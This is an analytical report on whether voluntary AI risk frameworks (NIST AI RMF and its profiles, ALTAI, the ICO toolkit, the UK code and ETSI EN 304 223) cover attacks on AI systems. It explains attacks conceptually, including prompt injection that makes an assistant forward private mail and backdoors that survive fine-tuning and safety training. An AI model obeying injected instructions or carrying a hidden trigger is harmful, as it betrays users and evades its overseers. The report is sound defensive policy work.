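# Do voluntary AI risk-management frameworks cover adversarial and security risks? Gap analyses of NIST, EU and UK guidance

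## The frameworks, the attacks, and what it means to cover a risk

An AI risk-management framework is a document that helps an organisation find, weigh and reduce the harm its AI systems might cause. Public bodies have issued many of them since the late 2010s, and most are voluntary. Three recur in research on AI security. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (AI RMF, 2023) comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) was written by an expert group for the European Commission in 2020. The AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. Security is one of several topics in these frameworks, alongside fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability.

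Organisations often use voluntary AI risk-management frameworks as security guides. Whether that is wise depends on how fully the frameworks address deliberate attacks on AI systems. Researchers try to find out through gap analysis, in which they compare what a document provides with a list of risks or requirements and note what is missing. They also need a rule for deciding when the document covers an attack, and this rule causes most of the difficulty.

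### The attacks

NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks, separate from the AI RMF, and intends to keep updating it. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and reviews the known defences. The definitions below follow it except where noted.

Attacks differ in when the attacker needs access and how much the attacker knows about the model. Some attacks require access to the data or code during training, while others require only the finished model. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and its internal numbers (the parameters, or weights), while a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read outputs.

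An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. For example, small marks added to a stop sign can make a car's vision system classify it as a speed-limit sign. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. If a model *f* classifies an input *x* correctly, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, small by some measure of distance, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) is wrong. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate which small changes move the output most. A black-box attacker has to query the model repeatedly, or build the adversarial example against another model and hope it also works on the target.

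Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or changes training examples so that the model learns a fault. Spammers tried this on Gmail around 2016 by sending millions of emails to teach its filter to let malicious messages through. Some poisoning makes the model perform worse. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in an image. The model then gives the answer the attacker chose.

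Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases they describe hit systems that kept learning from public input after release. They are more concerned about generative models, because developers often scrape the training data from the open web, where an attacker may be able to buy a domain that a dataset links to and swap the content. A relatively small share of poisoned data may be enough for the attack to work.

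Extraction is one of two forms of model theft. The attacker sends queries and uses the answers to work out the model's design or parameters, or to build an imitation. For example, a rival could query a paid translation service a million times and train its own model on the replies. According to research cited by Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker cannot extract an exact copy this way, and extracting even a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive in general. But researchers have used ordinary queries to recover one layer of a commercial language model, up to symmetries. Attackers often use extraction to prepare for other attacks, because knowing a model's weights and design lets them mount white-box attacks on it.

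Weight theft is a cruder attack in which someone copies the stored parameters, as when an employee downloads the weight files and takes them to a competitor. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, so this kind of theft seems to fall outside their list. Anyone who checks a framework against the list could therefore find every entry covered even if the framework contains nothing about stolen weights.

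Attackers may also want to learn about the training data or the people in it. Someone who queries a medical model might learn that a particular person took part in a study of a rare disease. Specialists call this membership inference. In one of the most widely used methods, the attacker computes the model's error on a record and guesses "member" if the error falls below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. This can work because training lowers a model's error on the examples it has seen. Related attacks reconstruct whole records, extract memorised passages from language models, or estimate a property of the dataset, such as the share of people with a sensitive attribute.

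A provision that recommends a defence against these privacy attacks can cover fewer of them than it seems to. Differential privacy, for example, mathematically guarantees a limit on how much an output can reveal about any one record, which protects against membership inference and reconstruction. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, which NIST's taxonomy also classes as a privacy attack, and Vassilev and colleagues cite negative results for using it to stop attackers inferring properties of the whole dataset. An organisation that adopts differential privacy because a framework recommends "privacy-enhancing techniques" has therefore addressed only some of the privacy attacks in the taxonomy.

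Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as text, so text from a stranger can work as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this. For example, a hidden line in an email can make the recipient's AI assistant forward private messages to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues liken the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Their definition of prompt injection also includes direct injection, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions. From here on, this report uses the term only for instructions hidden in text that the model reads. Current defences do not give full protection, and Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers build systems on the assumption that injection is possible. Injection can do more harm in agents, which let a model act through tools such as a browser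 or a code interpreter.

A supply-chain compromise reaches a system through something its builder got from someone else, whether data, a software library, a plug-in or a pre-trained model. For example, a company might download a free pre-trained model and adapt it for customer service without knowing that the publisher planted a backdoor. Studies in NIST's review found that such backdoors can survive both fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and additional safety training. This category overlaps with poisoning because the data or model may have been tampered with before the builder got it.

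Overlaps like this affect any count of the attacks a framework covers. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, matches its own eleven attack types to NIST's entries. It notes that NIST's taxonomy has three identifiers for model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself. The taxonomy also has separate identifiers for indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs", which the guide treats as one attack described by different objectives. Two analysts, each using a different list, could therefore agree on how to read every passage of a framework and still report different percentages.

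Kiribuchi and colleagues also list code injection and adversarial fine-tuning as absent from NIST's taxonomy. However, NIST's glossary has an entry for "fine-tuning circumvention", meaning further training that removes a model's refusals or other safeguards, which looks like much the same thing as adversarial fine-tuning. The index of attacks gives it no identifier, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether the glossary entry counts as coverage.

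### The three frameworks

Congress directed NIST to write the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, the agency released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after workshops and several public drafts. The framework is for organisations of every size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its core has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. Map covers identifying a system's context and risks, Measure covers assessing those risks, and Manage covers deciding how to respond to them. Each function has categories and subcategories, most of which are short statements of an outcome. The framework lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

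The framework's subcategories are brief, so a fair reading of what NIST offers on a given attack has to include two companion documents. The Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST released on 26 July 2024, applies the framework to twelve risk areas that generative AI creates or makes worse. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) puts the number of suggested actions in the profile at more than two hundred.

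NIST is revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, and in August 2026 its online resource centre still described the new version as in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these changes concerns attacks on AI systems, but the revision may change more than the White House asked for. NIST also released a concept note in April 2026 for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

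The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in 2018, wrote ALTAI. The group published ethics guidelines in 2019 with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and in July 2020 turned them into a questionnaire that teams can use to assess their own systems. Most of the questions about attacks are under the requirement of "technical robustness and safety". ALTAI produces no certificate, and nobody checks the answers. It predates both the public chatbots of late 2022 and the EU AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, and an ALTAI self-assessment is not a substitute for complying with the Act. The Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, but Dhiman reports that EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to defer the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

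The ICO published the first full version of its toolkit in 2022. It is a spreadsheet for organisations that use AI to process personal data, and it pairs risks to people's rights and freedoms with practical steps at each stage of a system's life. Its focus on personal data limits the risks it covers. The theft of a model that leaks no personal data does the owner great harm but may barely count as a data-protection risk. The ICO put its AI guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so the toolkit's wording may change.

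NIST's framework contains subcategories and suggested actions, ALTAI contains questions, and the toolkit contains controls and practical steps. Here, "provision" refers to any of these, meaning the smallest unit of a framework that its users are meant to address.

### What "voluntary" means

These documents are voluntary, and no regulator can punish an organisation merely for ignoring them. NIST states in a footnote to its taxonomy of attacks that the document creates no legal standard, requirement or defence under any law. A voluntary text can still gain legal weight from outside sources.

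The ICO toolkit is the clearest case because binding law already underlies it. UK data-protection law requires organisations to secure personal data with appropriate technical and organisational measures. A company can meet that duty without using the toolkit, but if it fails to meet it, the ICO can fine the company even though the toolkit is optional. Completing the toolkit's spreadsheet doesn't prove that the company's measures were appropriate.

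A legislature can also write a voluntary text into a statute. Colorado's original AI Act (SB 24-205), as Dhiman notes, recognised the AI RMF and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant escape liability by proving certain facts even if the accusation is otherwise sound. The AI RMF remained voluntary in Colorado, but following it would have had legal value there. The state repealed and replaced the Act in 2026, which removed that legal value even though the AI RMF itself had not changed. The original Act dealt with algorithmic discrimination, so the defence did not make the AI RMF a legal standard for security.

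Contracts do the same on a smaller scale. If a customer requires a supplier to "follow the NIST AI RMF", the supplier is contractually bound to do so, and the parties may later discover that they never agreed what following it involves. Courts and regulators can also use a voluntary text as evidence of what a careful organisation does. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's note to clients, suggests that a newer NIST draft on cybersecurity and AI could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This is only a forecast, and no court has to follow it.

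In each of these settings, someone may cite a framework as evidence that an organisation took care. That evidence is stronger if the framework had a specific requirement about the attack that occurred.

### When does a provision cover an attack?

People may say a document "covers" data poisoning whether it mentions the attack once in a list of threats or tells a named person to take a particular action against it by a particular date. A gap analysis that records only "yes" or "no" does not distinguish between them. The scale below separates four steps of coverage. It was made for this reference, and neither NIST nor the other issuers use it.

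A hypothetical bank retrains its fraud detector every month, partly on transaction records from an outside supplier. Here is an invented provision on data poisoning, written four ways.

| Step | What the text does | The invented provision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Named | Mentions the attack | "Threats to AI systems include data poisoning." |
| 2. Assigned | Gives someone work to do on it | "Before each retraining, the model owner assesses the risk of data poisoning and records the result." |
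| 3. Control specified | States a particular safeguard | "Before each retraining, the model owner checks every supplied data file against the cryptographic hash that the supplier published." |
| 4. Test given | States what counts as pass or fail | "Before each release, a tester plants records with a hidden trigger in a copy of the supplier's data and trains a trial model on it through the normal process. The release fails if the trigger makes the trial model clear more than 5 of 500 frauds that it otherwise catches." |

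The first version informs the bank and obliges it to do nothing. Under the second, somebody has a task, but two banks could comply with equal honesty and end up with very different protection: one commissions a month of analysis, the other writes "low" in a box. The third version removes most of that freedom. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor can ask to see the comparison. Only the fourth version lets an outsider tell whether the bank's process withstands an attack of the stated kind. (The figures in it are made up. A real test would need a reason for choosing 5 in 500.)

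The scale measures how specific a text is, not how much safety it brings. A hash check, for example, catches tampering with a file after publication, but it doesn't catch records that were already poisoned when the supplier computed the hash. The test in the last row imitates that second case, so a bank could follow the hash provision exactly and still fail the test. A skilled team, on the other hand, might read only the bare mention in the first row and build excellent defences.

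A general provision such as "The organisation keeps its AI systems secure" names no attack, so it falls below the first step for poisoning and for every other attack. A reader who has never heard of data poisoning will not learn of it from such a provision, and voluntary frameworks exist partly for such readers. Defenders of broad frameworks can fairly object that the provision includes poisoning by implication, and that a list of named attacks goes out of date. The objection has some force as a point about drafting, but it is weaker when judging whether a framework helps these readers.

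It would also be unfair to expect the fourth step everywhere. NIST designed the AI RMF to apply across sectors and uses, and a threshold that suits a fraud detector would make no sense for a medical scanner. Researchers also don't know enough to set a pass mark for every attack. Vassilev and colleagues say that the field lacks reliable benchmarks for defences against evasion and poisoning, so published results are routinely incomparable, and that new defences often look powerful until someone tries an attack their designers had not foreseen. They decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should tolerate because, they say, it depends on context. Omitting a lower step is usually harder to excuse, as when a document doesn't name an attack, or names it without saying what anyone should do about it.

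## What the general frameworks say about attacks

### Which attacks they name

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) deals with attacks mainly in section 3.3, a short passage on what makes an AI system "secure and resilient". The common security concerns listed there include adversarial examples, data poisoning, and the exfiltration, or unauthorised copying, of "models, training data, or other intellectual property through AI system endpoints". An endpoint is the interface where users send queries to a model and receive its answers.

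The passage clearly names evasion, poisoning and extraction. It is less clear whether it names weight theft, because an employee who copies the weight files onto a drive doesn't go through an endpoint. Read strictly, the passage leaves weight theft out, but the next sentence could be read to include it, since NIST describes a secure system there as one that keeps its "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" by preventing unauthorised access.

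NIST returns to attacks in an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software. It says that guidance published before the AI RMF could not "comprehensively address" evasion, model extraction, membership inference or availability attacks, which make a system slow or unusable. But the core of the framework, the tables of subcategories that organisations work through, does not name any attacks.

The AI RMF doesn't mention prompt injection either, a term only a few months old when NIST published the framework in January 2023. NIST added it in the Generative AI Profile, published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). Under information security, one of the profile's twelve risks, NIST warns that attackers may use generative AI to find and exploit flaws in other systems, and that generative AI is itself "vulnerable to attacks like prompt injection or data poisoning". The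 profile also lists model weights among the things an attack may expose, so it covers weight theft more clearly than the AI RMF does. Under data privacy, NIST adds that language models have revealed sensitive training data during attacks, and that even data found in only a few training samples can be at risk.

ALTAI (2020) lists three attacks under Requirement 2 (technical robustness and safety): data poisoning, model evasion and model inversion. Researchers usually use "model inversion" for attacks that reconstruct information about the training data, but ALTAI describes it as inferring the model's parameters, which is extraction.

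The ICO uses "model inversion" in the usual way. Its guidance on AI and data protection, the longer text behind the toolkit, describes an attack on a medical model that predicted the right dose of an anticoagulant. An attacker who knew some demographic facts about patients in the training data could use the model to infer their genetic markers. An analyst who searched ALTAI and the ICO guidance for "model inversion" would find it in both and might wrongly conclude that they cover the same attack.

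The ICO guidance also describes membership inference and adversarial examples, but it treats adversarial examples as a data-protection matter only in some cases. Stickers that make a car misread a road sign need not involve personal data, whereas a distorted photo that makes a face-recognition system misidentify someone can affect that person's rights.

### What they ask organisations to do

The AI RMF has one subcategory on evaluating security, MEASURE 2.7. An organisation that meets it has "evaluated and documented" the system's security and resilience, "as identified in the MAP function". MEASURE 2.7 gives no method for the evaluation and sets no required result. A company could meet it by testing its classifier, finding that anyone can fool it within ten minutes, and documenting that finding.

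The subcategory on safety, MEASURE 2.6, is stricter. To meet it, the organisation must demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". NIST sets no such condition for security. Under MANAGE 1.3, the company with the weak classifier would still need to plan a response to each high-priority risk, but NIST lists accepting the risk as one possible response.

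MEASURE 2.7 also depends on Map, where the organisation identifies the security concerns it will evaluate. No Map subcategory specifically tells it to look for attacks. The closest is MAP 5.1, which covers the likelihood and size of each possible impact. NIST suggests drawing on sources such as public incident reports and past uses of similar systems for this step. A team that had never heard of data poisoning could complete Map in good faith and still have no poisoning concerns to evaluate under Measure.

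The Playbook is more practical. Its entry for MEASURE 2.7, as reproduced on the unofficial site myctrl.tools, suggests red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker and record how the system responds. It also suggests security metrics such as "time-to-bypass", the time someone needs to get past a defence. The countermeasures it lists include authentication, throttling (limiting how many queries a user can send), differential privacy and training methods that make models harder to fool. It also recommends watermarking to deter extraction. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copied model, so it may discourage copying but doesn't prevent it.

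None of these suggestions comes with a target. If a red team needs forty minutes to get past a bank's fraud detector, the bank can record that time-to-bypass and check next year whether it has improved. But the entry gives the bank no basis for deciding whether forty minutes is long enough to deploy the detector.

Organisations can also skip the entry. On the web page for the *AI RMF Playbook*, NIST tells users to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them, and it says elsewhere that it doesn't expect users to review them all. A company can therefore truthfully say it uses the Playbook even if nobody there has read the part about security testing.

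The Generative AI Profile contains the most detailed actions on attacks. The seventh action for MEASURE 2.7, which NIST codes as MS-2.7-007, is to red-team the system against attacks including prompt injection, adversarial examples, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction. MS-2.7-001 is to assess threats such as backdoors, model theft and the exposure of model weights, and MS-2.7-008 is to verify that fine-tuning hasn't weakened a model's safeguards. Other actions call for threat modelling (GV-3.2-005), or working out in advance who might attack a system and how, and for regular adversarial testing (MP-2.3-005).

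However, the working group that helped NIST write the profile concentrated on governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from and how it has changed) rather than on attacks. NIST says that the suggested actions "primarily address these considerations", which probably explains why so many of them are about provenance.

It also makes the profile easy to misread. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses, and someone who counts the actions tagged "Information Security" could overestimate how much the profile does about attacks on AI, because the tag also covers attacks made with AI. GV-1.3-003, for example, carries the tag because it calls for a plan to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities. That may protect other people, but it doesn't secure the model against an attacker.

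Searching for the names of defences can be just as misleading. Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples, is a well-known defence against evasion, but the profile mentions it in MS-2.2-001 as a way to manage statistical bias in content provenance. MS-2.2-004 mentions differential privacy as a way to stop people linking AI-generated content back to individual human subjects, which is not the same as stopping membership inference. GV-6.2-005 mentions model weights, but it is about keeping redundant copies in case the originals are lost. These copies don't prevent theft, and could make it easier if the organisation guards them less carefully.

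The profile has an action that fits data poisoning better, MS-1.1-007, which is to evaluate the "quality and integrity" of training data. The methods NIST gives as examples are stakeholder feedback and chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults to see how a system responds. Neither seems likely to find a few hundred planted records in a dataset of millions.

In ALTAI, the expert group phrases its requests as questions. It asks whether a team has considered the three named attacks, whether it has measures to keep the system secure over its lifecycle, and whether it has red-teamed the system or had someone try to break in. It also asks whether the system has a cybersecurity certificate or complies with specific security standards. The red-teaming question could prompt a team to run a test it had not planned, but a team can answer "no" to every question and still complete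 the self-assessment.

The ICO is more specific about attacks that reveal personal data. Its guidance tells organisations that supply models to others to assess whether the models contain personal data or could reveal it under attack, and to reduce that risk. An organisation that offers a model as an online service can monitor queries for suspicious patterns and block the account behind them. It cannot do this after it hands over the whole model, because customers can then run unlimited queries on their own machines. The ICO therefore expects it to deal with the risk before sharing the model. This advice is useful because it links a safeguard to the attacker's level of access.

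### Suppliers and shutdown

The AI RMF has only one subcategory on evaluating security, but six on third parties. Under GOVERN 6, an organisation has policies on the AI risks from other companies (6.1) and a plan for failures in high-risk third-party data or systems (6.2). Under MAP 4, it maps the risks of each component (4.1) and identifies its internal controls (4.2). Under MANAGE 3, it monitors third-party resources and applies "risk controls" (3.1), and includes pre-trained models in its regular monitoring (3.2).

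This is a reasonable outline for managing suppliers, but the only specific risk it mentions is infringement of intellectual property or other rights. An organisation could meet GOVERN 6.1 with a copyright policy that never mentions tampering. Monitoring under MANAGE 3.2 would help if a pre-trained model started to perform badly, but it probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

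NIST's Generative AI Profile is more concrete. Its suggested actions include checking AI vendors and tools against databases of incidents and vulnerabilities (GV-6.1-009). An organisation's inventory of AI systems could also record each system's foundation model and the source, version and digital signatures of data (GV-1.6-003). NIST also suggests re-evaluating any model built on a third party's model (MP-4.1-007), which is worthwhile because backdoors can survive fine-tuning.

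These actions would make some supply-chain attacks harder, but each has a gap. A vulnerability database contains only flaws that someone has already reported, so a company could check it and still download a model with a new backdoor. A recorded signature helps only if somebody verifies it before using the file, and the inventory action doesn't include verification.

MANAGE 2.4 is the AI RMF provision most relevant to attacks that have succeeded. It calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". This could limit the damage from several kinds of attack. For example, someone with the authority can switch off an AI assistant that starts forwarding private messages because of prompt injection, or a chatbot that users have taught to produce abuse.

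But someone has to notice a problem before MANAGE 2.4 can be applied. In extraction and membership inference attacks, the model may answer each query as its developers intended while the attacker learns from the answers. Because the model's performance can look normal, MANAGE 2.4 may never be used. The subcategory also doesn't specify what evidence should lead to a shutdown or how quickly it should happen.

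An organisation may also hesitate to switch off a system it relies on. The profile partly addresses this with actions to test fallback arrangements, which may include doing the work by hand (GV-6.2-006), and to rehearse the response to incidents in third-party systems (part of GV-6.2-003). A bank that suspects its fraud detector has been poisoned can turn it off if staff have practised reviewing suspicious payments manually, but may otherwise leave it running while it investigates.

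### How far each attack is covered

Each cell in the table below shows the highest step a document reaches on the coverage scale, which runs from naming the attack (1) through assigning work (2) and specifying a control (3) to giving a test (4). "Privacy inference" covers attacks that reveal training data or facts about the people in it.

| Attack | AI RMF | Playbook entry for MEASURE 2.7 | Generative AI Profile | ALTAI, Requirement 2 |
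|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 1 (section 3.3, Appendix B) | 2 (red-teaming) | 2 (MS-2.7-007) | 2 (question on types of attack) |
| Data poisoning | 1 (section 3.3) | 2 (red-teaming) | 2 (MS-2.7-007, MS-1.1-007) | 2 (same question) |
| Extraction | 1 (section 3.3, Appendix B) | 3 (watermarking) | 2 (MS-2.7-007) | 2 (same question, as "model inversion") |
| Weight theft | Not named | Not named | 2 (MS-2.7-001) | Not named |
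| Privacy inference | 1 (section 3.3, Appendix B) | 2 (red-teaming) | 2 for membership inference (MS-2.7-007); 3 for personal data in outputs (MP-4.1-009) | Not named |
| Prompt injection | Not named | Not named | 2 (MS-2.7-007) | Not named |
| Supply chain | 2 (GOVERN 6, MAP 4, MANAGE 3) | 2 (security audits of third parties) | 3 (GV-6.1-009) | Not named |

The ICO material doesn't fit easily into the table because it covers attacks only insofar as they affect personal data. It reaches the third step for privacy inference, since monitoring queries is a specific safeguard, and the first step for evasion.

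Several of the grades are open to dispute. The AI RMF gets only a 1 for evasion, poisoning and extraction because the text that names these attacks is separate from the subcategory that assigns work. A reader could reasonably combine the two, since Section 3.3 explains what security means and MEASURE 2.7 tells organisations to evaluate it. That reading would raise all three grades to 2. The Playbook entry gets a 2 because it describes the attacks and suggests red-teaming in the same place. ALTAI's grades are generous, since a team can answer the question by briefly considering poisoning.

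The supply-chain grades may also be too high. The AI RMF calls for plenty of work on third parties, but as the copyright example shows, organisations could do that work without looking for tampering. An analyst who counted only provisions on deliberate compromise would grade the AI RMF lower.

Despite these doubts, the frameworks do address attacks on AI. The AI RMF names most of the attacks in the table, and the Generative AI Profile suggests actions organisations can take against all of them. It is more accurate to say that some frameworks ignore particular attacks, as ALTAI does with prompt injection, but ALTAI came out before prompt injection had a name.

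Read alone, the AI RMF names attacks but says little about what to do about them. Its companion documents add more guidance, but most of it is about testing. A red-team exercise can show a bank that its fraud detector is easy to poison, but the bank still has to work out how to fix it. The documents specify few controls, and those give only partial protection. For example, scanning a model's outputs for personal data may catch a leaked phone number, but it can't stop someone inferring from the model's confidence that a patient was in the training set.

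No cell reaches the fourth step. The closest provision is GV-1.3-002 in the profile, under which an organisation chooses its own "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and uses them in deciding whether to deploy a system. NIST tags this action with weapons-related information, false content and dangerous content, but not with information security, so an organisation that followed the tags might set no threshold for resistance to attack.

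### The case for leaving the details open

NIST deliberately left detailed requirements out of the AI RMF. In an appendix on the framework's aims, NIST says it should be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and should apply to any AI technology. NIST also does not set a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. It says organisations should follow their sector's rules where those exist and otherwise "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. It recommends using human judgment to choose metrics and exact thresholds.

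This is reasonable because a hospital that uses AI to read scans and a studio that uses it to draw game characters face different attackers and have very different things to lose. A control that made sense for the hospital could cost the studio a lot of money for little benefit. If the framework required it, the studio might well stop using the framework.

General wording also lasts longer. MEASURE 2.7 doesn't mention prompt injection, but an organisation can test a chatbot for it under MEASURE 2.7 without waiting for a new edition. ALTAI's list of three attacks was useful in 2020, but a team that treats the list as complete will now miss one of the main threats to language models. A fixed test with a published pass mark would also give developers a reason to prepare for the test instead of for real attackers, and NIST warns that organisations can oversimplify or game measurements of risk.

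NIST also didn't intend the AI RMF to replace security standards. Section 3.3 refers readers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Risk Management Framework, which deal with the security of organisations and their information systems. NIST's web page *AI Research* explains that some cybersecurity risks to AI are the same as for other software, including the security of the underlying hardware and software. Weight theft is such a risk, because weights are files that a company can protect with the access controls, encryption and monitoring it uses for other valuable files. The AI RMF's omission of weight theft therefore matters less if the organisation also follows the security standards.

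The argument is much weaker for attacks that exploit how a model learns. Access controls won't stop a customer with a valid account from extracting a model through its answers, or a stranger from putting a sticker on a road sign to fool a model. In the 2023 appendix that lists evasion, extraction and membership inference, NIST wrote that existing guidance did not deal with these attacks comprehensively, and it made no exception for the two frameworks in section 3.3. So for these attacks, the AI RMF sent readers to documents that NIST itself considered incomplete. NIST has since started to fill this gap with guidance specific to AI security, but an organisation that uses only the 2023 text will miss it.

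Letting each organisation set its own risk tolerance also has a drawback. In the Playbook's suggestions for Manage, NIST recommends more oversight for systems where the organisation tolerates less risk. This works well if the organisation would bear the losses from an attack. But if a lender's model leaks its customers' financial histories, the customers suffer much of the harm, while the lender decides how much risk is acceptable. NIST accepts that using the AI RMF alone won't "provide the appropriate incentives", so laws, contracts or customers have to supply them.

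NIST could have been clearer about attacks and still left these choices to organisations. MEASURE 2.6 contains no numbers and suits any sector, yet under it an organisation is expected to show that the remaining safety risk is within its tolerance. A security version might read: "The AI system withstands the attacks identified under Map to a degree that the organisation's risk tolerance allows." A matching Map subcategory could have organisations consider evasion, poisoning, model theft and any newer attacks that apply to their system. The hospital and the game studio could both follow these provisions and reach different answers, but neither could meet them just by documenting that its system is easy to attack.

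## What security-specific guidance adds

Since January 2023, public bodies have begun to address attacks that exploit how a model learns, a gap in the AI RMF. The UK's code is finished and has become a European standard, while most of NIST's guidance is still in draft. The EU has a voluntary code for the most capable models, but its binding article for high-risk systems does not apply yet.

### The UK code and the European standard

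The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles for developers, system operators and data custodians. The government wrote a separate code because it considers AI distinct from other software, citing data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as examples. Vendors that only sell models or components fall under other guidelines, according to Jackson (2025), in *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice for Companies Developing AI*. A company that buys a model from a reseller may therefore have a supplier that has never applied the code.

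The UK government meant the code to become an international standard. It announced that it would submit the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and later update its own version to match ETSI's (UK government, 2025). ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports that the specification has 72 trackable items across five phases, from design to end of life.

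In December 2025 ETSI issued a revised version of the specification as a full European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) points out that the standard has more authority than the specification because national standards organisations voted to approve it. The standard remains voluntary. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations, which suggests that a company meeting the standard gets no automatic credit for complying with the EU AI Act.

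In the code's provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An organisation that claims to follow the code must meet the requirements but may skip the recommendations. Because making that claim is voluntary, "shall" has less force here than in a statute, unless a contract requires compliance.

Whether a provision uses "shall" or "should" is a poor guide to how much it demands. In the *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, provision 1.1 requires that an organisation's security training "shall include AI security content". One slide on data poisoning might be enough. Provision 3.1 is more important but uses both verbs. It requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage risks ("shall"), but only recommends ("should") that their threat modelling address AI-specific attacks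 such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. A company could meet the mandatory part without considering any of those attacks.

Principle 2 goes further than the general frameworks by requiring organisations to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. This is close to the requirement missing from MEASURE 2.7 of the AI RMF. But the principle doesn't specify how strong an attack the system must withstand. Read literally, it can't be met, because no known defence stops every adversarial example. Auditors would have to decide how much resistance is enough, and could easily disagree.

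The code is most specific about poisoning through public data. Developers shall record where they got the data, such as the address of a scraped page, and when they collected it. These records help developers respond to poisoning, though they don't prevent it. If researchers discover that an attacker bought an expired domain in March and replaced the images on it, a developer can check whether it collected images from that domain before or after March. Without the records, the developer might have to discard the whole dataset or risk training on poisoned images.

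Under the code, developers shall apply controls against attacks through a model's query interface, such as limits on the rate of queries. Rate limits make extraction slower and more expensive, though an attacker with many accounts can get around them. Developers also publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they release, which let customers detect tampering in transit but not a backdoor planted before release.

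### NIST's cybersecurity drafts

NIST is working on two documents that connect AI to its established security guidance. It renamed both after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST left its earlier publications unaltered, so anyone who searches its website for "AI security" may now miss the latest pages.

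The first document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework is a voluntary list of security outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. According to Crowell & Moring, the profile adds AI-specific considerations and a proposed priority to each outcome. A security team that already uses the framework can therefore work on AI within it instead of starting a separate programme.

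Only one of the profile's three focus areas, "Secure", is about protecting AI systems. "Defend" is about using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" is about resisting attackers who use AI. The draft presents all three side by side, and Megas and colleagues ask reviewers whether that is useful. Anyone counting provisions would need to separate the three, because advice on AI-written phishing emails, for example, doesn't protect a company's own model from poisoning.

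The profile is also a limited source of tests. The Cybersecurity Framework describes outcomes, such as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data, and leaves the method to the organisation. A profile can give a bank's training data high priority, but it would have to depart from the framework's usual form to specify how many planted records the bank's fraud detector must tolerate.

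NIST published the text as a preliminary draft, a stage before the "initial public draft" that usually opens its formal review. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. When NIST announced the preliminary draft, it planned to release the initial public draft during 2026. As of autumn 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

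The second document is a set of control overlays. An overlay selects security and privacy controls from a catalogue and adapts them to a particular situation. The catalogue here is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which US federal agencies must use to protect their information systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists five planned uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and the work of AI developers.

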